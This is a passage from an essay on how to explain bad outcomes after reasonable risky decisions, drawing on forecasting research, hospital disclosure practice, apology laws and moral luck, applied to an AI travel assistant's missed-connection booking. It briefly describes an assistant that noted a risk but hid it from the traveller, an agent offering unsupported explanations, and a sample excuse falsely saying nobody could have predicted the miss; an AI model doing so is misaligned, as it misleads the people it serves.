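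These results also weaken the commercial case for numbers, because an improbable event usually doesn't happen, and then words do better. Suppose an adviser makes many forecasts of 20% and calls each one "unlikely". Based on the first experiment, compared with an adviser who uses numbers, this one gains 0.80 standard deviations four times in five and loses 0.96 the fifth time, for an average gain of about 0.45. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different groups reading a single story, but it shows that a firm concerned only with its image might prefer the vague word. The better argument for numbers is that a traveller can use them to make a choice and check them later.

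Directionality is probably only part of the explanation. The numerical forecasts in Collins and Mandel's experiments contained the word "chance", which a reviewer suggested also points towards the event. Collins and Mandel disagreed but had not tested this. Jenkins and Harris (2020) did find, in two later experiments, that communicators lose credibility when the direction of a phrase clashes with the outcome, whether or not the outcome was probable. However, the result for low probabilities was weaker in a 436-person experiment that Jenkins and Harris describe on a poster. When a flood occurred, people rated "doubtful" as less correct than "small chance", but an expert who had said "doubtful" lost no more credibility than one who had said "small chance". A missed connection is also a low-probability event, so replacing "unlikely" with "a small chance" may not help the firm much.

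Vague words also can't tell a traveller what risk they ran, because nobody knows how readers will interpret them. Participants in Collins and Mandel's second experiment put "unlikely" at 48% on average, far from the 0% implied by the flood charts, and their answers varied widely. Perhaps some of them gave the chance that the stock would *not* rise. Jenkins and colleagues also cite a 2014 study in which people were more willing to take a medicine when its side effects were described with numbers, apparently because vague wording made the risks seem larger.

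People tend to prefer to be given odds as numbers but to express them in words, as psychologists have known since at least 1990. OpenAI's models are also meant to use ordinary language by default.

### Odds that arrive after the loss

In all these experiments, the forecaster stated the odds before the outcome. A stranded traveller may see no odds until the firm explains what went wrong. No experiment seems to have tested what happens when the person or system that made a decision first mentions the odds after it has turned out badly, so we can't assume that the advantage of numbers carries over.

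Stating the odds only after the event could do less harm than stating them beforehand, or more. The word "unlikely" presumably does harm by creating an expectation that the event then breaks, and a phrase that arrives afterwards creates no such expectation. But an expert who says "20%" in advance takes a risk, because anyone can check the forecast against what happens. A firm that first says "10%" after a missed flight has taken no such risk, and the traveller may suspect that it chose the number to suit itself, which could make giving the odds worse than giving none.

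McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) found that the blame people assigned after a terrorist attack depended on how severe and upsetting it was, and hardly at all on how likely it had been. A missed flight is much less serious, but a low probability may not reduce blame much there either. Some researchers have had an expert give the original probability to people judging a harm. An expert with nothing at stake is in a much better position to do this than a firm defending its own booking.

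What the firm can honestly say depends on when the figure first existed and who saw it:

- If the traveller saw it before paying, the firm can repeat it: "Before you booked, we told you that about 10 in 100 travellers miss this connection."
- If the assistant recorded it but kept it to itself, the firm should admit both facts: "The assistant noted this risk before booking but did not show it to you."
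- If someone worked it out after the complaint, the firm should say that too.

Only the first case resembles the experiments. The second is harder to write, because the traveller may ask why nobody mentioned the risk. But a traveller who reads "the risk was 10 in 100" with no mention of timing will probably ask that anyway.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A firm might accept that numbers are clearer but still worry that mentioning uncertainty will make it look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this with 4,249 people in four online experiments and 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Participants read short news reports on subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some reports gave only a figure, some added a numerical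 range, and some added a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

Combining the four online experiments gave these changes in trust, in standard deviations, compared with reports that mentioned no uncertainty:

| How the report expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

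The range slightly reduced trust in the number and barely affected trust in its source, while the verbal statement reduced trust noticeably more. The format also mattered. In the third experiment, trust in the number did not drop when the report said unemployment had fallen "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", but it did when the report gave the range without the central figure or wrote it as "±99,000". Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make people see the number as uncertain.

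The BBC test used a live article reporting an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Readers who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the extra uncertainty, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. In the migration experiment, people hostile to immigration trusted the figures less in general, but adding a range affected their trust no differently from other people's. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey experiment with 10,519 people that found much the same for COVID-19 figures. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in its source.

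A small loss of trust in the number isn't necessarily bad. The aim should be *warranted trust*, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that someone who had never thought of an unemployment figure as uncertain has good reason to rely on it a little less after seeing the range.

Leaving out uncertainty can reduce trust later. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the researcher Charlotte Dries recalls that during the pandemic people heard claims without their uncertainties, and were irritated when the evidence and guidelines changed because they didn't understand why. This is an observation, not an experiment, but it fits the case of a traveller who heard only "you'll make your connection".

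No reader saw the uncertain facts in the news reports turn out wrong. People can see weather forecasts fail, so forecasts are closer to the missed connection. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied how people use such forecasts, and LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes experiments in which students decided each winter night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing and nothing otherwise. By the same kind of calculation as for the tight connection, salting cost less on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six.

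Every student saw a forecast temperature, and most saw something more. LeClerc compared their trust in the forecasts on a five-point scale:

| What the forecast added | Average trust |
|---|---|
| "20 out of 100 days like this" it will freeze | 2.82 |
| A "20% chance" of freezing | 2.58 |
| An instruction to salt or not to salt | 2.21 |
| Nothing | 2.14 |

Students who saw odds in either form trusted the forecasts more than students who saw only a temperature. The difference in trust between the two forms could have been due to chance. When LeClerc doubled the size of the forecast errors, trust fell by a similar amount in every group, but the errors harmed decisions less among students who saw the odds.

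All this applies to students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Stating the odds gave no advantage among students who saw the less accurate ones first. Their trust stayed low even after the forecasts improved, averaging 2.36 on the accurate forecasts, compared with 2.86 for students who had started with them. A traveller whose first booking ends in a missed flight resembles the students who started with the less accurate forecasts, so better wording may do little to win back their trust.

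In another version of the task, the best possible advice still recommended salt on 45 nights, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 29 of them. This is a good model of an assistant whose sound decisions often look wrong. Across several versions of the advice, students who also saw the probability trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only the advice (2.74 against 2.49 on a six-point scale), and they followed the advice more often. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, suggests this may be because people already know that forecasts are uncertain, so they find a forecast more plausible when it includes the uncertainty.

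### When AI systems state their confidence

Research on AI systems mostly concerns people deciding whether to take a system's advice. In one earlier study reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people shown confidence scores accepted more of the AI's high-confidence recommendations and fewer of its low-confidence ones. But their decisions were no better overall, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

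Hedged language did worse. It made people less confident and less willing to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate, which suggests that they doubted right and wrong answers alike. Even if the hedging was sincere, it failed by the standard of warranted trust. According to the review, seeing how an AI performs can also influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate, so one missed flight may influence the traveller more than a calibrated estimate of 10%.

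Numbers can also confuse people. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave nurses and shift planners a tool that forecast how many staff a ward would need. Each forecast came with a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true number should fall 95% of the time. Users often misread the interval, and it made them less confident in their decisions. They liked the tool's explanations of its advice, but the explanations didn't make them significantly more likely to accept the advice.

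Rollwagen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening. When the AI expressed its uncertainty as a frequency, people were better at adjusting how much they relied on it. Together with the trust ratings from the road-salting task, this result modestly supports using "10 in 100" over more technical formats.

### Wording for the missed connection

Here is a poor explanation of the missed connection:

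> Missing this connection was very unlikely, as 90% of passengers have no problem. It was just bad luck that nobody could have predicted.

It is short and sounds sympathetic, but almost every phrase in it causes trouble:

| Phrase | Problem |
|---|---|
| "very unlikely" | It points away from the very thing that has just happened, and readers will disagree about what it means. |
| "90% of passengers" | The traveller can't tell which passengers these are or where the figure comes from. |
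| "have no problem" | It names only the good outcome and leaves the traveller to work out the risk. |
| "just bad luck" | It leaves out the assistant's decision to accept the risk. |
| "nobody could have predicted" | It is false, because the assistant had put the risk at 10%. |

A better version takes more words:

> You missed your connection because your first flight landed 40 minutes late and you had only 45 minutes to change planes. About 10 in 100 travellers with this connection miss it, and about 90 make it. The figure comes from last year's records for 45-minute connections at this airport, and it ranged from 7 to 14 in 100 depending on the month. The assistant did not know that your first flight would be late. It noted the risk of a missed connection before booking but did not show it to you. It accepted the risk because the fare was $300 lower, and it estimated that missing the connection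 would cost you about $1,500.

The main advantage of "10 in 100 travellers with this connection" over "a 10% chance" is that the writer has to name the group the figure describes. It is also easy to compare with a risk of 3 in 100 on another itinerary. A firm that wants to add a word such as "unlikely" should put it after the number and leave out "only", because it steers how the traveller feels about the risk.

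Naming both outcomes keeps the sentence from emphasizing only one. "About 90 in 100 make it" is true, but on its own it reads like a reproach to someone who didn't. The number who miss comes first because the traveller was one of them.

The monthly range does the work that "it could have been higher or lower" would do badly. It follows the format that held up best in the unemployment reports, with a central figure and then a range in plain words. All of the range lies below the break-even point of 20 in 100. If the worst month had reached 25, the firm would need to say which month the traveller flew in. (Whether the figure is right in the first place is a matter for the review.)

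The sentence about the fare and the cost of a miss separates the forecast from the argument for booking, as Collins and Mandel recommend. It also gives the traveller a figure to correct. Someone travelling to a funeral can accept the 10 in 100 and still reply that $1,500 was badly wrong.

"It did not know" is more careful than "it could not have known", because the record shows only what information the assistant had, not what else it could have looked up.

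Nobody has tested this message on people who have just missed a flight, but a firm that sends many such messages could. It could choose two honest wordings, such as "10%" and "10 in 100", and send each to a random half of the travellers who miss a connection. It should then ask them how satisfied they are and how many people in 100 they think miss that connection. Satisfaction alone would be a poor guide, because a soothing message could please travellers without helping them understand the risk they would face next time.

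## How clinicians explain bad outcomes to patients

A surgeon can choose the right operation, perform it well and still leave the patient worse off. Many hospitals now have a set procedure, called *disclosure*, for telling the patient or family what happened, why, and what happens next. Medicine has the most developed practice of explaining harm that followed a sound decision, so it is the obvious place to look for a model.

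Explaining bad outcomes to patients is a fairly new practice. O'Connell writes in *Disclosure After Adverse Medical Outcomes* (2019) that twenty years earlier many clinicians, hospitals and insurers would "dissemble, deny, and defend". In the late 1990s, reformers asked hospitals to tell patients about harm and apologise (Benjamin and Gallagher, *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, 2026). The University of Michigan and others then began to offer compensation when an error had caused the harm, without waiting for a lawsuit.

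These efforts grew into *communication-and-resolution programmes*, in which a hospital looks for harm early, talks openly with the patient, analyses the event, supports everyone involved and settles what it owes. The US agency that runs Medicare now requires hospitals to state whether they have one. The UK and the Australian state of Victoria have made candour a legal duty. But Benjamin and Gallagher think few hospitals run their programmes reliably.

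### From the first conversation to the finding

O'Connell describes a four-step approach that he helped to design: anticipate what the patient and family will think and feel, investigate, disclose the findings, and resolve the matter. The patient's medical needs come before all four steps. In its 2026 guidelines, CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, tells staff to stabilise the patient and then hold the first conversation as soon as possible. An AI system following the same order would find a stranded traveller a seat on the next flight before explaining what went wrong.

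In the first conversation, the clinician expresses sorrow, gives the known facts in plain language, explains what they mean for treatment, and leaves the name and contact details of someone who will follow up. CRICO warns against phrases such as "If there was an error", "I apologize for whatever happened" and "These things happen to the best of people". The first sounds like a legal hedge, the second is too vague to acknowledge anything in particular, and the third is a bid for the patient's sympathy.

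The first account should also state what happened without guessing at the cause. University of Utah Health's *How to Disclose Medical Errors and Unanticipated Outcomes* describes a patient with a dangerous abdominal infection who went a night without treatment and got much worse. It suggests saying, "You did not receive the antibiotics we intended to give you last night." "We screwed up" would be premature, even though the staff had made a mistake, because anyone who said this right away would probably have left out most of what went wrong. A specialist had asked for a higher dose, the new order defaulted to the following morning, and the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse all failed to notice.

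O'Connell suggests that clinicians say "You deserve more than a guess" and ask for patience. The agent that bought 72 eggs instead offered two explanations in one conversation, with no evidence for either.

To make sure the promised investigation happens, O'Connell recommends a trained coordinator who follows the case to the end, because staff easily lose track of patients who move between wards and hospitals. Investigators mainly ask whether the care was reasonable, meaning that it met the standard expected of similarly trained clinicians with the information and resources they had at the time. This is close to the test for a reasonable bet, and it doesn't depend on the outcome.

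CRICO also tells staff not to alter the medical record afterwards, and not to speculate or assign blame in it. This protects the record as evidence of what people knew. Staff may not disclose peer-review materials, so a patient may hear the conclusion of the hospital's review without seeing everything it was based on.

### Two paths

What happens next depends on the finding. O'Connell sets out a separate path for each case:

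| | Care was reasonable | Poor care caused the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Regret** | Sympathy, but no apology of fault | Sympathy and an apology of fault |
| **Explanation** | Answers to the family's own questions | What went wrong, and how the hospital knows |
| **Changes** | None needed | Steps to protect other patients |
| **Money** | No offer, and the hospital defends any claim | A route to fair compensation |

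Take the heart patient from Baron and Hershey's experiment, whose bypass carried an 8% risk of death, and suppose that he has died after a well-performed operation. O'Connell would have the surgeon anticipate the family's questions, listen, empathise and only then explain. His suggested opening is "We really sympathize with how differently this has turned out than we had hoped." (That seems thin after a death. It would suit a disappointing knee operation better.)

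The surgeon should listen before explaining, because the family may be upset about something the surgeon hasn't considered, such as why nobody phoned them sooner, and explaining surgical risk wouldn't answer that. The surgeon should show that the family's view makes sense from their perspective, without necessarily agreeing with it. For a patient who survives with complications, O'Connell suggests acknowledging "how upsetting it is to be facing another set of procedures".

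The surgeon shouldn't assume that the family has accepted the explanation. Families often have new doubts over the following days, and O'Connell suggests saying "Your questions and concerns are completely normal" and trying again to answer. None of his suggested sentences contains a probability.

O'Connell argues that if the care was reasonable, nobody could normally have prevented the outcome. That is true of a complication that would have arisen whatever the surgeon did, but not of a bet. Without the bypass, the man would probably have lived for some years with his pain, and the traveller would have got home with the comfortable layover. To explain a lost bet honestly, a clinician or AI system has to admit that another choice would have avoided the harm, and then say why that choice looked worse at the time.

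The two paths also don't fully cover carelessness that makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose the assistant never looked up the delay records, but they would have supported the booking. A hospital following O'Connell's scheme would probably treat this like reasonable care, because poor care didn't cause the harm. But telling the traveller only that the booking was sound would be misleading. The firm should admit that the assistant skipped the check and explain why checking would have changed nothing.

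Staff probably need the path without fault most often. O'Connell says that most bad outcomes follow reasonable care, and hospital figures fit this. At Erlanger, a hospital system in Tennessee, reviewers found no medical error in 65% of reported adverse events, according to Insurance Journal (2018). In two Massachusetts hospital systems, 91% of events did not qualify for compensation, as Mello, Kachalia and colleagues report in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs* (2017). But the hospitals were judging themselves, and an event may fail to qualify for compensation for reasons other than good care.

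### What patients want to hear

*The views and experiences of patients and health-care professionals* (Sattar, Johnson and Lawton, 2020) combined 15 interview and focus-group studies from seven countries, with 829 health professionals and 376 patients, relatives and members of the public. Patients wanted information, sincere regret and a promise of improvement. Information was hard to get, and some patients threatened legal action to get it. Patients were satisfied with what they learned in only one of the studies, in which one patient said of the doctor that "he laid it on the line and gave me the facts".

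An apology after a medical error matters to most patients, but a full explanation matters to slightly more. *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* (Shannon, Espin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,500 members of US health plans about medical errors. Among those surveyed, 97.1% cared about getting a full explanation, 98.7% about learning how the provider would prevent similar errors, and 87.6% about getting an apology.

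Those answers concern errors. When care was reasonable, a hospital can still give all the information and express regret, but it may have nothing to improve. Patients don't necessarily accept that distinction. For *Perceptions of the general public and physicians regarding open disclosure in Korea*, Ock, Kim and colleagues (2016) spoke to 16 physicians and 18 members of the public. When it was unclear whether there had been an error, almost all the physicians opposed disclosure. Several members of the public still wanted regret and an apology. One said, "Whether the doctor admits it or not, an apology is a must." Some wanted compensation.

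In the studies that Sattar and colleagues reviewed, many clinicians supported disclosure in principle but admitted to leaving things out. One physician talked of having to "put the right spin on it". Others described the event in clinical terms that would stop the family from connecting the harm to an error. Some kept quiet because they thought it was kinder ("My job is to relieve anxiety, not to create it"), although patients said they wanted the details. Clinicians were also less inclined to mention an error that had done little harm, so the outcome affects who gets an explanation as well as how people judge the decision.

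Clinicians can also overestimate their own openness. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, a survey of Malaysian doctors, only 28 of 276 gave answers about sample cases that met the researchers' definition of disclosure, but 139 believed that they disclosed errors to their patients. Firms should probably ask customers whether their letters are frank, rather than rely on their own judgment.

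### What people say they would do

People seem less inclined to sue when a physician discloses what happened, at least in hypothetical cases. Ock, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the expected effects of disclosure of patient safety incidents using hypothetical cases in Korea*, interviewed 700 members of the public face to face. Each read eight cases, which varied in whether there was clearly an error, whether the harm was minor or major, and whether the physician disclosed what had happened.

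The odds that someone would intend to sue were 0.41 times as high with disclosure as without it. If half of people would intend to sue without disclosure, for example, about 29% would with it. Disclosure also raised trust in the physician by 1.24 points on a ten-point scale. The severity of the harm mattered far more than disclosure, as the odds of intending to sue were 23 times as high after major harm as after minor harm.

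In these cases, the physician disclosed and explained the event, sympathised, promised a thorough investigation, apologised, guaranteed reasonable compensation and assured the patient that it wouldn't happen again. After a reasonable bet goes wrong, a firm could honestly offer only about half of that, and the experiment can't show which half produced the effect.

Disclosure also made people less likely to think an error had occurred (odds ratio 0.63), even though half of the cases described clear errors. If disclosure makes people overlook real mistakes, the extra trust isn't warranted.

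### What people did

Records of real claims are better evidence than studies that ask people to imagine an injury, because those people haven't lost wages or met a lawyer. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,131 claims made to the University of Michigan's health system between 1995 and 2007. Starting in 2001, the hospital admitted fault and offered compensation when its investigators found an error. When they found none, it explained why and defended against the claim.

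| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly claims per 100,000 visits and hospital stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Monthly lawsuits per 100,000 visits and hospital stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Share of closed claims that the hospital paid | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Total liability costs fell by about 59%, but the programme may have caused only part of the drop, because claims were also falling across the state in the later years and the study had no comparison group. The University of Michigan's health system also employs its doctors and owns its insurer, which makes it much easier for everyone to agree on one account of what happened.

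Later studies dealt with some of these problems. According to the Armstrong Institute, a patient-safety centre at Johns Hopkins, Erlanger's new claims fell by about two-thirds even though its doctors are not hospital employees. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals with similar hospitals that had no programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and no hospital's liability trends got worse. This result is more modest than Michigan's and probably more reliable.

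*Recognition of medical error* (2025) describes a study by Painter and colleagues of 15,028 disclosures of serious events, which found no overall increase in malpractice claims. So the common fear that candour invites lawsuits has little support. But Schultz (2024), reviewing ways to reduce complaints and claims against doctors, rates the evidence that candour prevents lawsuits as very weak.

All of these totals combine patients injured by errors with patients who had bad outcomes despite good care. Lawsuits could have fallen simply because hospitals promptly paid the patients injured by errors. If so, we can learn little from the figures about how well an explanation works without payment. The traveller who lost a reasonable bet is like the patients who had bad outcomes despite good care.

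Fewer lawsuits also don't prove that patients are better off. Among Americans who reported a harmful medical error, those who got poor communication or none were 4.5 times as likely to have emotional effects lasting more than a year, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *CARe Forum study underscores role of open communication in patient recovery from harm events*. Poor communication or silence may well prolong distress, but people who are still distressed may also remember the conversation as worse than it was, and a survey can't easily separate the two explanations.

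### Apologies at the bedside and in court

Shannon and colleagues filmed 49 teams, each with a doctor and a nurse, as they told an actress playing a patient about an error. In 30 sessions, the error was that a nurse had misread "7U" of insulin as 70 units. In the other 19, staff had lost a tissue sample from a suspicious growth. The conversations averaged just under ten minutes and contained 154 apologies, about three each, though two conversations had none.

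The clinicians apologised at many points in the conversation, and Shannon and colleagues think it matters where an apology comes. In 94% of the sessions, somebody apologised in response to the patient's feelings, as when a nurse told a frightened patient that she had every right to be upset. In 41%, somebody tied an apology to the clinician's own feelings, as when a surgeon mentioned a "very sleepless night". Shannon and colleagues warn that such apologies can sound as if the clinician is sorry mainly for themselves, though they did not test this on real patients. An AI assistant should have even less reason to describe its own distress to a stranded traveller.

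Both scenarios involved clear errors, so the study can't show how a team should talk about an operation that was worth its risk but went badly. A clinician who copied these apologies after providing reasonable care could easily admit to an error they didn't make.

Thirty-nine US states and the District of Columbia bar patients from using certain apologies or expressions of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped these laws would lead doctors to speak more freely and patients to sue less.

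McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) studied state apology laws, which limit the use of physicians' apologies as evidence in malpractice trials. They used eight years of claims from a large national insurer, covering 90% of US physicians in one specialty. The laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment for physicians who regularly performed surgery. For other physicians, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

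McMichael and colleagues suggest that an apology gives patients new information. A patient who feels worse after taking a new drug may blame the illness until the doctor apologizes. The patient then has a reason to suspect an error and look for other evidence of it, even though the apology is inadmissible in court. Surgical patients are more likely to know the risks already, so an apology tells them less.

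By contrast, *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* reports that an earlier analysis by Ho and Liu found malpractice payments were 13% lower in states with apology laws. Their data came from a national register of cases that ended in payment, which left out claims that patients lost or dropped. The insurer's records used by McMichael and colleagues are more complete, which favours their finding. Neither analysis counted how many doctors apologised, so both measured the effect of the laws rather than the effect of apologising.

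Lesaca (2026), in *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits*, describes a 2025 experiment in which written apologies made little difference to whether people would sue. He concludes that an apology is worth making for ethical reasons and works best as one part of a full programme. (Experiments on apology outside medicine have produced their own puzzles, which belong with the wider question of regret.)

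### What the patient agreed to

An explanation of a bad outcome sounds different to people who were told about the risk beforehand. If the heart patient's family first hear of the 8% risk after his death, they may wonder what else the surgeon kept from them.

The leading British case on telling patients about risks is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it because she thought that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

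The UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

The ruling fits the missed connection well, although medical law doesn't govern flight bookings. The risk is about the same size and, as in the medical case, the assistant noted it but didn't tell the person who would bear it. The test also considers the particular patient, which covers the traveller on the way to a funeral.

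The ruling also distinguishes recommending an option from keeping quiet about its risk, which can be wrong even when the recommendation is sound. A firm could therefore defend the booking and still owe the traveller an apology that admits fault for not mentioning the risk, provided there was a practical way to ask them.

CRICO (2026) finds that communication failures in its malpractice claims arise most often from how clinicians explain known risks, clinical decisions and new information, and less often from unexpected events. Even foreseeable complications of defensible care can lead to a claim. The data include only cases in which somebody complained, so they can't show how often a good warning prevents a complaint.

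A patient who consents to a bypass operation with an 8% risk of death accepts the dangers of competent surgery, but not the surgeon's carelessness. Yet in *Thoughts and Behaviors of Chinese and Japanese Doctors*, some Chinese doctors thought that a family should forgive a minor error if the doctor had explained the possible complications in advance.

Consent covers only the person who gave it, and the warning behind it must also be specific enough to affect that person's choice. A consent form that lists forty risks in small print may help the hospital in court, but it does little to help the patient decide. Likewise, a user who accepts an assistant's terms of service, which say that travel plans may go wrong, hasn't consented to a 45-minute connection.

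### "A known complication"

The most serious criticism of a separate process for bad outcomes that were nobody's fault is that a hospital can use it to hide errors. A clinician who tells a patient "this is a known complication" may be telling the truth and still mislead them, because how often an injury happens doesn't explain why it happened to this patient.

Surgeons sometimes injure the bile duct while removing the gallbladder, which is a recognised risk of the operation. In the Malaysian survey, 99.2% of doctors called an insulin overdose a serious error and 96.9% said the same of a sponge left inside a patient, but only 79.5% said so of a bile duct injury. If doctors disagree about the same case, a hospital that wants to avoid paying can usually find one who will call the injury a complication rather than an error.

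Quoting the complication rate doesn't show whether an error caused a patient's injury. Suppose the operation injures the duct in 4 of every 1,000 patients, 3 despite careful surgery and 1 because of a surgeon's error. Telling an injured patient that "it happens to 4 in 1,000" is accurate, but the figure includes the injury caused by error, so on that evidence alone there is a one-in-four chance that an error caused this patient's injury.

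The same goes for the missed connection, because last year's 10% includes people who missed their flights after somebody sent them to the wrong gate.

O'Connell writes that families often accept accounts that aren't fully candid, because they trust doctors and nurses and can't judge complex care themselves. He has seen staff justify deception with thoughts such as "I will lose my license" and come to see themselves as the victims. The hospital also has a motive to be less than candid, because whether it pays depends on its own finding.

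He replies that the hospital should offer an independent review when a family remains dissatisfied. The hospital loses little by offering first, because if the family hires a lawyer, the lawyer will order a review anyway. The offer also shows that the hospital is confident in its finding. This is a good answer, but it depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer, since a reviewer who relies on the hospital for work isn't very independent. Reviewers also know how the case ended, as the dispute over the radiologist's missed tumour showed, so they may err in the patient's favour.

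Another weakness of independent review is that only people who are already suspicious will ask for it. A family that believes the outcome was a "known complication" won't. To catch the cases where that explanation is wrong, somebody has to check a sample of the events the hospital classed as reasonable care, including ones nobody disputed.

O'Connell says communication and resolution programmes last where hospitals put honesty above self-protection, keep their promises, review cases quickly and objectively, and require staff to take part. They struggle where reviews are slow or open to internal politics, or where an insurer's main aim is to avoid paying. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) argues that such programmes uncover safety problems that the traditional response misses, because investigators don't have to wait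 for litigation.

Patients and families can also help with an investigation, because they sometimes know things that the staff don't. Benjamin and Gallagher describe Learn Together, a British programme that involves them in this way. In one study that Sattar and colleagues reviewed, a relative wanted to know why staff had moved a patient to another room, because the move might have disoriented her. Similarly, a traveller may be the only one who knows that the assistant's last message gave the wrong gate.

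### What carries over to AI systems

An AI firm could already adopt most of this procedure. It could solve the traveller's immediate problem, state the facts, hold back the cause until somebody has checked it, and name a person to contact. It could then report its finding and take the steps the procedure sets out for that finding. Much of this would be quicker than in a hospital, because a booking log is short and nobody has to track down the staff who were on shift. But the firm would have to stop the assistant from guessing at a cause in its first message.

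Other parts of the practice depend on the clinician's continuing relationship with the patient. A patient often has to go on seeing the same doctor or hospital, which gives the doctor a reason to be honest and lets the patient see over several months whether the doctor and hospital keep their promises. A traveller may never use the assistant again, and the assistant may not remember the trip. The firm can provide some of this continuity by keeping the case open and making one employee responsible for it, but it can't replace years of knowing a family doctor.

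A doctor who admits an error may also lose their licence. Fear of this leads some clinicians to hide errors, but the risk also makes an admission more credible. An AI system has no licence and loses nothing by confessing, so its confession carries little information. Somebody who can lose something therefore has to vouch for the finding. In practice this is the firm, which has the same reasons as a hospital to prefer the explanation "known complication".

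After an operation goes wrong, the family can ask the surgeon what she saw, why she didn't stop and whether she would do it again, and they can watch her face as she answers. Her memory may be faulty or self-serving, but she was there when the decision was made. An AI assistant's answers may have no connection with its original choice, so some questions need to go to a person who has read the assistant's log and can say "we don't know" when it doesn't contain the answer.

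## Regret, apology and compensation when nobody was at fault

When a patient is harmed despite reasonable care, a hospital that follows O'Connell's scheme offers the family sympathy but no apology that admits fault. But a stranger could also offer sympathy, and unlike the stranger, the surgeon performed the operation. Philosophers have disagreed for about fifty years over whether someone who blamelessly causes harm owes more than an onlooker does. Their answers affect what a firm should say to the traveller whose assistant booked the tight connection, and whether it should pay for the hotel.

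### The lorry driver

In *Moral Luck* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger would be horrified, but the driver would feel something more, because he was driving. Williams called this *agent-regret*, the regret people feel about something because they did it themselves, which often brings a wish to make amends. Friends would rightly tell the driver that he wasn't to blame, but Williams thought people would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

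Williams also pointed out that a person who regrets something wishes it had gone differently, but not necessarily that they had acted differently, all things considered. So someone who loses a reasonable bet can feel agent-regret about a decision they would make again.

Williams's main example is a gamble by a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in Tahiti. Williams thought that only success could justify the painter's choice, but some failures count against him more than others. If he arrives and turns out to have no gift, he was wrong to go. An injury that ends the project on the way would mean the sacrifice was for nothing, but it wouldn't show that he chose wrongly. A late plane is more like the injury, since it reveals little about how well the assistant chose.

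Thomas Nagel replied to Williams in a paper with the same title. He described a conflict in how people judge each other, known as the problem of *moral luck*. People think that someone deserves blame only for what he controls, yet they blame him more when things he doesn't control turn out badly. Nagel didn't count the blameless driver as an example, because that driver feels terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. A driver who had neglected to have his brakes checked would be an example if the bad brakes contributed to the child's death. He would blame himself for the death, but if no child had run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes.

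An assistant that skips a quick search of the delay records is like the driver with the bad brakes. It was careless, but nobody will mention the search if the traveller makes the flight.

Nagel also challenged the idea of a reasonable bet. He argued that someone who launches a revolution or signs a treaty with a dictator can be blamed if it goes badly, even if the choice was reasonable given what they knew, because the result partly determines what they have done. On this view, the leaders of a failed uprising bear some responsibility for the punishment of the soldiers who followed them. Nagel may have described accurately how people judge, but the experiments on outcome bias give a reason to distrust that kind of judgement, since students in them marked down a gambler for losing on a fair roulette wheel.

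### Owning a harm without being to blame for it

In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Susan Wolf (2001) argues that the driver should treat the harm as his. She describes an unnamed virtue, a willingness to answer for one's actions and their consequences without defining that responsibility as narrowly as possible. Someone with this virtue who breaks a vase in a friend's house offers to pay for it, even if it isn't clear that they were at fault. Most people would think less of a guest who said "that wasn't my fault" and left, even if the guest was correct.

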